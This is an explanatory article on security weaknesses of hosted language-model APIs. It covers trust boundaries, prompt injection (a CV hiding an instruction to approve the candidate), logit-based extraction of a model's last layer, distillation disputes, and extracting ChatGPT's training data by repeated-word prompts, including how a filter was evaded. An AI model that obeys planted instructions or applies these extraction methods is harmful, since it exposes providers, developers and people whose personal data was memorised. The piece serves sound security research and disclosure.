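# Security vulnerabilities in large language model APIs: how outputs are extracted, redirected or altered

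## What happens to an API request, and where can its output leak or change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training and running one takes computing equipment that few organisations have, so most people reach these models over the internet. The provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, hosts the model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API). The developer, a customer of the provider, builds an application that sends requests to the API and receives what the model generates. The end user is the person who uses that application.

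This arrangement puts the provider's model, the developer's instructions and the end user's documents, all of them confidential, on the same servers, often alongside requests from strangers. A weakness in the pipeline can expose this material, send an output to the wrong party, or change the output.

### The path of a request

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of an application that scores CVs for recruiters. Suppose a recruitment firm builds one. When a recruiter uploads a CV, the firm's program assembles a prompt from a system prompt (the developer's instructions, usually hidden from the end user), the text of the CV, perhaps some passages from the firm's own files, and a list of tools. A tool is a function, such as a calendar search or an e-mail sender, that the program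 can run if the model outputs a request for it.

The request may go straight to the provider or pass through a gateway, which is software or a service that relays requests between customers and providers. A gateway has access to every prompt and answer it relays. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, points out that a developer who buys through a reseller cannot verify which model served the request unless someone adds a way to check.

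When a request reaches the provider's interface, the service checks the caller's credentials, applies rate limits and content policies, and starts counting tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads and writes, and providers bill by the token. The service then arranges the request in a fixed order. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, a hidden message from OpenAI comes first, followed by the tool definitions, the developer's message and the conversation so far, including any tool results. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens.

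The machines that process the sequence also serve the provider's other customers, called tenants. To keep its processors busy, the server batches requests, running prompts from several tenants through the model together. It also uses prompt caching, which stores the intermediate values the model computes for each token at the start of a prompt. A later request that opens with exactly the same tokens can reuse those values, which makes the reply faster and cheaper. On most of OpenAI's recent models, a cached input token costs a tenth of the normal rate.

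Customers can see that saving, so someone who submits a guess and gets an unusually quick or cheap reply learns that matching text was already in the cache. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning that information leaks through timing, size or cost instead of through the content. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, but the problem can remain within a single application. OpenAI tells developers that a separate cache key for each user helps to stop one user from probing for another's text.

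The model's own work is a calculation that it repeats for every token of the answer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, set out its last steps. The network first reduces the whole prompt to a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state. It multiplies that list by a matrix **W** and obtains *l* raw scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. In the models that Carlini and colleagues cite, *h* runs to a few thousand while *l* lies between 32,000 and about 100,000. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

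*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₗ))

The server samples a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, many APIs also returned the log-probabilities (the logarithms of *p*) of the most likely tokens, and let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen scores before the softmax. Both features reveal more about the model than the text alone does.

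Sampling is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that answers also vary at "temperature zero", the setting at which the model always takes the most likely token. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that batch size varies with server load. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a different batch size changes how the processor splits up long sums and the order in which it adds the parts. Because computers round as they go, a new order can give a slightly different total. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that may be enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the firm's output without anyone having read or steered it, so a changed answer is weak evidence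 of an attack.

The service usually streams the answer back token by token. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each packet, so if the service sends one token per packet, an eavesdropper can work out the length of every token. If the output is a tool call, the firm's program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the model a new request, which now includes text that neither the firm nor the recruiter wrote.

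### Who keeps the conversation

The model retains nothing between requests, so either the customer or the provider has to keep the transcript. In a stateless service, the customer keeps it and sends all of it with each request. This is the default for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, resends the system prompt, the project context and every earlier message and tool result with each new message, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. In a stateful service, the provider stores the transcript, and the customer sends only the new message and an identifier. OpenAI offers both arrangements, and Anthropic has a beta version of stored threads that expire five minutes after the last request.

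The two designs have different weaknesses. With a stateless API, the model's only record of the conversation is the transcript that the customer's program sends. Anthropic allows developers to write earlier assistant messages, so an intruder who can edit the customer's copy of the transcript can insert sentences that the model will receive as its own previous answers. Providers do protect some parts of the transcript. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, return the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, and Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* reports that any change to the ciphertext produced an error.

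A stateful API creates a second copy to protect. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and this limit does not apply to anything attached to a stored conversation. The developer can view saved responses in a dashboard, and presumably so can anyone who takes over the account. Even with stateless use, OpenAI's prompt cache may hold encrypted intermediate values, though not the text itself, for up to 24 hours.

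### Five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line between parties that should not be able to read or control each other's data. Zhou and colleagues draw five in a model service.

- TB1, the client boundary, has the developer or end user on one side and the provider's interface on the other. Everything an outside caller learns about the model passes through it, including log-probabilities and response times.
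- TB2, the tenant boundary, separates customers whose requests share a server.
- TB3, the instruction boundary, lies inside the prompt. It separates the developer's system prompt, the end user's input and third-party content such as web pages, files and tool results, in decreasing order of authority.
- TB4, the provider boundary, has the developer and end user on one side, and the provider and any gateway on the other. The customer hands over data and gets back an answer, together with claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.
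- TB5, the supply boundary, runs between the provider and the outside sources of its training data, model files and software libraries.

An attack at TB1 would probably harm the provider, whereas at TB4 the provider is the suspected attacker. Zhou and colleagues observe that most model-centred research assumes the provider can be trusted and therefore leaves out TB4.

They also describe how several boundaries can fail in one application. For example, a program that retrieves web pages and calls a commercial model through an intermediary picks up an attacker's instructions from a page, then sends its context to an address the attacker controls. Meanwhile, another tenant recovers the program's system prompt from cache timing, and the intermediary switches to a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens. Testing a defence against only one of these attacks would provide little evidence that the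 whole service is safe.

Zhou and colleagues write that TB3, which lies inside the prompt, has "no enforcement point in current models". Elsewhere, a provider can check credentials at its interface and give each tenant a separate cache. Within the prompt, the firm's instructions, the recruiter's question and the applicant's CV are all tokens in the same sequence. Providers train models to prioritize system instructions over user text, and user text over tool results, but this is a learned tendency, and no component blocks a sentence in the CV from acting as an instruction.

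David C explains the difference through SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and input, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Marking untrusted text, or training the model to distrust it, makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate the risk.

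His cautious forecast, that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, concerns the model, not everything built around it. A developer can still enforce the boundary from outside, for example by denying e-mail access to a model that has just read a stranger's document. Zhou and colleagues count such designs as structural guarantees because they hold whether or not the model resists the planted text. These designs make the application less flexible, since it can no longer do tasks in which untrusted text has to decide the next step.

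### What an attacker can do to an output

Extraction means using the service to obtain something that should have stayed hidden, such as the model's weights, a system prompt or another person's data. Carlini and colleagues used ordinary API access to recover the whole matrix **W** of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to certain mathematical symmetries, for under 20 dollars. OpenAI and Google afterwards changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

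Redirection means that an output, or the data behind it, goes to a party with no right to it. For example, a program reads an attacker's web page and then sends its context to the attacker's address.

Alteration changes an output's content but not its recipient. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter, who cannot see the line, receives a recommendation that the applicant in effect wrote. This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The same technique can redirect the output when the hidden instruction concerns a tool rather than a recommendation.

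### Flaw, vulnerability, breach and jailbreak

A flaw is any defect in how the service works. It becomes a vulnerability when it lets someone cross a trust boundary. For example, answers that vary with the server's load are a flaw for a developer who needs repeatable results, but the variation alone doesn't give anyone access to anything. People can disagree about whether a flaw is a vulnerability. A Cryptography Engineering post describes replaying encrypted reasoning blocks from one account in another, which the services accepted. According to the post, Anthropic saw no security implications, while OpenAI called the report unreproducible.

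A breach occurs when someone actually obtains protected data or control. A shared cache with measurable timing is a vulnerability from the day it goes into service, but there is no breach until somebody uses it to recover another tenant's prompt. Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers with OpenAI's prior approval and deleted the data afterwards, so their work was an authorised demonstration of a vulnerability rather than a breach.

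A jailbreak is a request that gets a model to produce content its provider has trained it to refuse. A successful jailbreak violates the provider's policy and may have serious consequences, but it does not necessarily expose or alter anyone else's data. Zhou and colleagues still list jailbreaks as crossing TB1 because they treat the model's compliance with policy as a security property in itself. Under the narrower definition of a trust boundary, a jailbreak alone is not a vulnerability of the service, although an attacker may use one as a step towards extraction.

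Zhou and colleagues sort 25 classes of attack by adversary and boundary. The classes that most directly involve outputs are listed here, each with the party it could harm.

| Class of flaw | Effect | Attacker | Victim | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight extraction from log-probabilities | Extraction | API customer | Provider | TB1, client |
| Distillation (training a copy on the model's outputs) | Extraction | API customer | Provider | TB1, client |
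| Training-data extraction | Extraction | API customer or end user | Provider, and people whose data the model memorised | TB1, client |
| System-prompt extraction | Extraction | End user | Developer | TB1, client; TB3, instruction |
| Leakage from a document store | Extraction | End user | Developer, and people named in the documents | TB1, client; TB3, instruction |
| Cache and scheduling side channels | Extraction | Another tenant | Tenant whose prompt is in the cache | TB2, tenant |
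| Packet-size side channel | Extraction | Eavesdropper on the network | End user | TB1, client |
| Direct prompt injection | Alteration | End user | Developer | TB1, client; TB3, instruction |
| Indirect prompt injection | Alteration or redirection | Author of a web page, file, e-mail or tool result | Developer and end user | TB3, instruction |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | Alteration | Author of planted documents | Developer and end user | TB3, instruction |
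| Exposure of stored prompts and outputs | Extraction or redirection | Provider or gateway | Developer and end user | TB4, provider |
| Model substitution and false token counts | Alteration, overcharging | Provider or gateway | Developer | TB4, provider |
| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Alteration | Upstream supplier of data or model files | Provider, developer and end user | TB5, supply |
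| Jailbreak | Breaks content policy | End user or API customer | Provider, and anyone the content harms | TB1, client, in the survey's broader sense |

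## How much of a model can be copied through its API?

An API customer can try to copy a model by calculating its weights from the scores that the API returns, or by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Researchers have calculated weights of commercial models this way, but only those of the last layer, and most providers have since restricted the API features that the method relied on. Distillation needs only ordinary answers. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of distilling its Claude models without permission.

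### Why logits reveal the last layer

The matrix **W** turns the *h* numbers in the hidden state into *l* logits, where *l* is much larger than *h*. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and Carlini and colleagues based their 2024 attack on this restriction.

A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a hidden state of two numbers. Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). To get D's logit for prompt 1, the model multiplies D's row of **W**, (2, 1), by the hidden state: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

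| Token | Row of **W** (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose an attacker can see the logits but not **W** or the hidden states. The column for prompt 3 equals the column for prompt 2 minus the column for prompt 1, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. Unrelated lists of five numbers would not behave like this, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden state contains two numbers.

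The attacker puts the logits from *n* prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix **Q**. Then **Q** = **WH**, where **W** is the model's final weight matrix and the columns of **H** are the hidden states, each of length *h*. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others, and the rank of **WH** cannot exceed *h*. If **W** and **H** both have rank *h*, as Carlini and colleagues found for the larger models they tested, the rank of **Q** is exactly *h*. The attacker needs slightly more than *h* prompts to see the rank stop growing.

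Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which factors **Q** into **UΣV**ᵀ. The diagonal entries of **Σ**, called singular values, measure how strongly the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In the toy case they are about 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Rounding errors turn the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each new prompt and then stopped at 2,048.

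The estimated number of dimensions was exact or off by one for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which nominally has 768 dimensions but was estimated at 757. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757.

The same decomposition yields an altered form of **W**. In the toy case, the attacker could use the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as a substitute matrix, in which D's row is (4, 7) instead of (2, 1). With suitably altered hidden states, the substitute produces exactly the same logits, so the attacker can't tell from them which matrix the provider uses. The substitute also preserves the relations between tokens, so row C is the sum of rows A and B in both matrices. In general, the attacker obtains **UΣ** = **WG**, where **G** is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

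Carlini and colleagues prove that for a standard transformer, the architecture behind current language models, **G** cannot be determined from logits alone. They mention one possible way around this. Providers usually store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and perhaps only one choice of **G** would give weights limited to the few values those bits can represent. Finding that choice is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known for the worst cases.

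### Rebuilding the logits from a few log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use logit bias to restrict a model's output to a set format, for example, but an attacker could use it to bring any token into the top five.

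Call the most likely token *r*, and suppose the attacker wants the logit of an unlikely token *i*. Adding a large bias *B* to *i* pushes it into the top five, so the API returns its log-probability *y*ᵢ next to *y*ᵣ. Each log-probability is the token's score minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. That logarithm is the same for both tokens, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

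*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*

For prompt 1 in the toy case, D is the top token with a logit of 4, and E is last with −1. A bias of 10 raises E's logit to 9, so its returned log-probability is 5 higher than D's. Subtracting the bias from this difference gives −5, the original gap between E and D.

One query can measure four tokens against the reference, so the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, then moves to the next prompt. This gives only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The differences are enough to find *h*. In the toy table, if we subtract each column's D logit from every number in that column, the column for prompt 3 still equals the column for prompt 2 minus the column for prompt 1.

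The attack also works with less information, at a higher price. If the API returns only the top token's log-probability, the attacker can lower another token's logit by 1 and measure how much more likely the top token becomes. That increase depends on the other token's original probability *p*:

*p* = (exp(*y* − *y*′) − 1) / (1/*e* − 1)

Here *y* and *y*′ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the change. If the API returns no log-probabilities, the attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes a given token the top token. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the top-five method took a quarter of a query per logit, the single log-probability method took one, and the best method without log-probabilities took 3.7.

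The team attacked five OpenAI models that were on sale on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered dimensions were correct, but asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost to find it | Cost of extracting **W** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
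| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for extractions the team chose not to carry out because it wanted to protect the weights. For ada and babbage, the extracted matrices matched the real ones with a typical error below 0.001 per entry, after the researchers corrected for **G**.

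The last layer is a small part of a model. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last-layer matrix, **W**, contains about 131 million of its roughly seven billion weights, or just under 2%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the calculation there is no longer a single matrix multiplication. They also say that learning the last layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences. Learning it does reveal the model's width, which is a clue to its total size.

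### What providers changed, and what still leaks

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, adopting defenses like those the paper proposes. The simplest is to remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. A milder option is to refuse requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be combined. A provider could also add noise to the logits, or add fake dimensions to the last layer, which the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

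Later papers differ on what the APIs return. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. These were enough to work out any other token's log-probability by searching for the bias at which that token becomes the most likely. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers now return one log-probability per generated token and no longer offer logit bias. Yet *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API exposes log-probabilities for several of the most likely tokens, and includes tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

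These accounts are consistent if OpenAI is an exception to the general trend, or if it kept the feature only for some models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are both old, so tests on them don't show what OpenAI's newest models return. Either way, a list of top log-probabilities is much less useful to this attack if the attacker can't use a logit bias to choose which tokens appear in it.

Ellis and colleagues also show that the stricter interface still reveals information about the model's architecture. Their method, NightVision, uses prompts with no obvious continuation, such as odd mixtures of scripts and symbols. If the attacker samples the next token many times, such a prompt yields a wide range of tokens, each with its log-probability. After enough sampling, many prompts have a large set of tokens in common. The attacker arranges the log-probabilities of those shared tokens in a matrix and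 estimates *h* from its singular values, much as Carlini and colleagues did. NightVision then estimates the number of layers from the time the model takes to respond to long prompts, calibrated on models of known size.

On 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least three billion parameters, estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by about 53%, even when the researchers supplied the correct hidden dimension. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model and cost 12 to 190 times as much as the original attack. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would come to $400,000 for an approximate description of the architecture, without any weights. So the restrictions seem to have worked fairly well against this kind of theft, though they haven't kept the architecture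 completely secret.

API users may be able to estimate a model's size without log-probabilities. Ellis and colleagues describe how Li (2026) asks a model obscure factual questions and estimates its number of parameters from how many it gets right. The reasoning is that a model has to memorise such facts, and a larger model can store more of them.

Where logit bias is still available, it can reveal more than Carlini and colleagues thought. In exact arithmetic, an attacker can learn only the differences between logits, but Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the actual values by exploiting rounding in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*. Rounding becomes coarser at each power of two, such as 32, because the gap between neighbouring numbers that a computer can store doubles there.

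In one example, two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 for one prompt, and 29.875 and 27.875 for another. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's, which should put the second token just ahead. For the first prompt, both scores are stored as 32, because storable numbers there are too far apart to record such a small lead. The scores tie, and the first token wins if the server's tie-breaking rule favours it. For the second prompt, both scores are just below 32, where storable numbers are closer together, so the lead is recorded and the second token wins. The chosen token therefore reveals which pair of logits the model produced.

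Chen and Gong ran the attack against three widely used serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for all 128 test inputs on each program, using about 119 API calls per input on average. In a separate experiment, they extracted the whole last layer of a very small model, again up to an unknown **G**, using only the tokens it output.

The researchers ran all the servers themselves, and the attack assumes that a prompt's logits stay the same from one query to the next. When they changed how many requests the server processed together, 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed slightly. On a busy commercial service, where batch sizes keep changing, the logits would probably shift while the attacker was measuring them. Providers that want to keep logit bias can also subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. This removed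 the extra leak in every test, but an attacker could still measure the differences between logits.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) builds on the idea of adding noise, proposing changes to the logits so that their rank no longer reveals *h*. The logits also determine the model's answers, so a provider has to check that these changes don't make the model less useful.

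### Copying behaviour by distillation

None of these measures prevents distillation. To distil a model, someone sends it many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The training adjusts the student's weights so that each token of a saved answer becomes more likely. The student can have a different size and design, and its owner does not need to know *h* or **W**.

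On 23 February, Anthropic's blog post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made further accusations on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

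The breakdown by company comes from Infobae and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), and all the figures are Anthropic's own.

| Accused company | When Anthropic published the figure | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
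| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | September 2026 | over 3.4 million, June and July |

According to The Hacker News, the companies in the February case bought access through commercial proxy services that resell Claude. These services spread requests over large pools of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic.

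The prompts still looked unusual. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes them as very numerous, highly repetitive and focused on a few capabilities, such as coding and reasoning. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

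Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from industry partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The company has since added systems that look for coordinated accounts and attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. It also applies stricter identity checks to educational, research and start-up accounts.

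The evidence against Alibaba was simpler. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that more than 3,500 accounts used the same prompt, which instructed Claude to write out its reasoning, and that Anthropic therefore treated them as one operation. According to Infobae, Anthropic says the results became training data for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The figures imply about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 700 in the February case. The campaign apparently lasted for months and reached nearly three million exchanges a day, even though traffic this concentrated should be easier to detect.

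The exchanges in these counts are not necessarily training examples. Anthropic can observe requests to its own service, but it mostly has to infer what a competitor did with the answers. Infobae reports that Moonshot, by Anthropic's account, forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own. Those requests served Moonshot's customers whether or not the company also trained on the answers. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot recovered some of Claude's hidden reasoning, which goes beyond copying visible answers.

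Other developers have made accusations like Anthropic's. Just Security reports that in February OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. Exame reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert accusing six named Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. These reports make it more plausible that distillation is widespread, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts.

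### The case that distillation is normal

Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters reported in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) say Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who says distillation is widely used in the AI industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" that other companies need to climb. Tian is not neutral, since SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused three months later.

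Anthropic's February post calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, through fraudulent accounts, from a country where it doesn't sell access. It also argues that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons.

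Another objection is that Anthropic itself trained Claude on copyrighted works, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* points out. A US court held that this was fair use, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated authors' books. Someone who defends training on other people's books as fair use may find it awkward to condemn training on Claude's answers. But the objection doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent, and Anthropic bases its complaint on its terms of service and regional restrictions, not on copyright.

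Anthropic's February post says that the exchanges violated the company's terms of service and regional access restrictions. Some press coverage goes further. The Hacker News calls this use of distillation illegal, and Tom's Hardware says that it violates US export controls. Breaking a company's terms may have legal consequences, but these are accusations, not court findings. Fortune (2026) places the dispute within a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

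### Weights, behaviour and terms of service

Researchers distinguish between copies that match a model's performance on some kind of task and copies that give the same output for every input. Carlini and colleagues call these goals accuracy and fidelity. Their attack aims at fidelity because it recovers weights from the model, but it recovers only one layer, which can't generate text by itself. Distillation aims at accuracy by training a new model on the original's saved answers. This can produce a working competitor, but the new model has different weights and may behave quite differently on tasks the saved answers didn't cover.

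Copying a model doesn't necessarily break the provider's terms. Carlini and colleagues extracted real weights with OpenAI's approval, and a laboratory that distils its own model copies its behaviour without breaking anyone's rules. A customer can also break the terms without copying anything. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, which would violate the regional restrictions even if none of Claude's answers were used for training.

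The leak of **W** was a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, because the API gave callers information that OpenAI meant to keep secret, and OpenAI could fix it by changing the API. Distillation uses only the answers that the service exists to provide. A provider cannot withhold them without closing the service, so it has to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this can take months.

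## Can users extract training data and system prompts?

Some answers contain text that the provider or developer meant to keep private, such as passages from the training data or the system prompt. Training data is harder to extract than the system prompt, because users can extract only passages the model memorised, and models memorise a small part of what they train on. The system prompt accompanies every request, so the model always has its text available.

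### How chat training hides memorised text

Training mostly teaches a model general patterns, but the model can also reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. Researchers call this memorisation.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorisation in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). A passage is discoverably memorised if the model completes it correctly when given its real beginning, and extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorise about 1% of their training data. Nasr and colleagues prompted an open model, GPT-Neo 6B, with random scraps of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. This extracted about 35% of the passages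 in their sample known to be discoverably memorised.

Chat assistants seemed much safer. Providers make them by further training a base model, which continues any text, to answer conversationally and decline certain requests. When Nasr and colleagues sent random snippets to gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the tokens it generated were part of 50-token passages copied from known web text. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training, the figure was at least 0.85%.

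The chat format explains part of this difference. The model's reply always begins after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a user can't directly make it continue a half-finished document. The model may also decline to continue. But a further test showed that the memorised text is still in the weights. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from the chat model by another method, and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of the passages, while the instruct model completed 75%. A provider that ran this standard test on the chat model alone would have greatly underestimated how much it had memorised.

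### The ChatGPT extraction study

Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by having it repeat a single word indefinitely. After hundreds of repetitions, it often switched to unrelated text, a small part of which was copied from its training data. They suspect that a long run of one token has a similar effect to the marker that separates documents during training, after which the model starts afresh. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the internal values for repeated tokens came to resemble those for its start-of-document marker. This supports the explanation, but LLaMA 7B did not output training data when this happened, so the explanation remains a hypothesis about ChatGPT.

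For $200 in API fees, the team extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They included paragraphs from novels, program code and people's contact details. The team checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained personal information the model had memorised. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's summary, over 5% of the output in the most productive configuration was copied directly from the training data.

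OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for each output. An output counted as a copy only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that text. To set this threshold, they checked news articles newer than the dataset they compared them with, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that number.

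Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though it can't show which copy of a passage OpenAI used. The automatic search also misses many copied passages. It found 70 among 494 outputs, while the researchers found 150 by searching the web by hand. Their estimate of the total number of memorised passages is much less certain. A statistical extrapolation gave at least 1.5 million memorised 50-token sequences, and they thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions. The larger figure assumes that further queries to ChatGPT would keep producing new passages much as they did with GPT-Neo 6B.

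The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing. OpenAI responded by filtering prompts that repeated a single token, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account of security research at Dropbox. ChatGPT also began to flag requests for endless repetition as a violation of its terms, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that the terms banned automated data extraction but did not mention repetition.

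Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter missed prompts repeating a two-token phrase, so the attack still worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported this on 24 January 2024, and five days later they saw that OpenAI was blocking those prompts too. Their evidence of copying was weaker than Nasr and colleagues'. The longest matching run they list for GPT-3.5 is 43 tokens, which would fall short of the 50-token threshold, and GPT-4 reproduced a Bible passage closely but not exactly. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed both findings as training-data extraction.

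Each filter blocked one way of extracting the memorised text but didn't remove it from the weights. The study's 2025 conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, described two attacks that undo chat training, up from one in the earlier version.

### Extracting whole books

OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" in its January 2024 response to a lawsuit by the New York Times (Fortune, 2024). The company also suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts. More recent evidence suggests that some models reproduce famous books at length with little manipulation.

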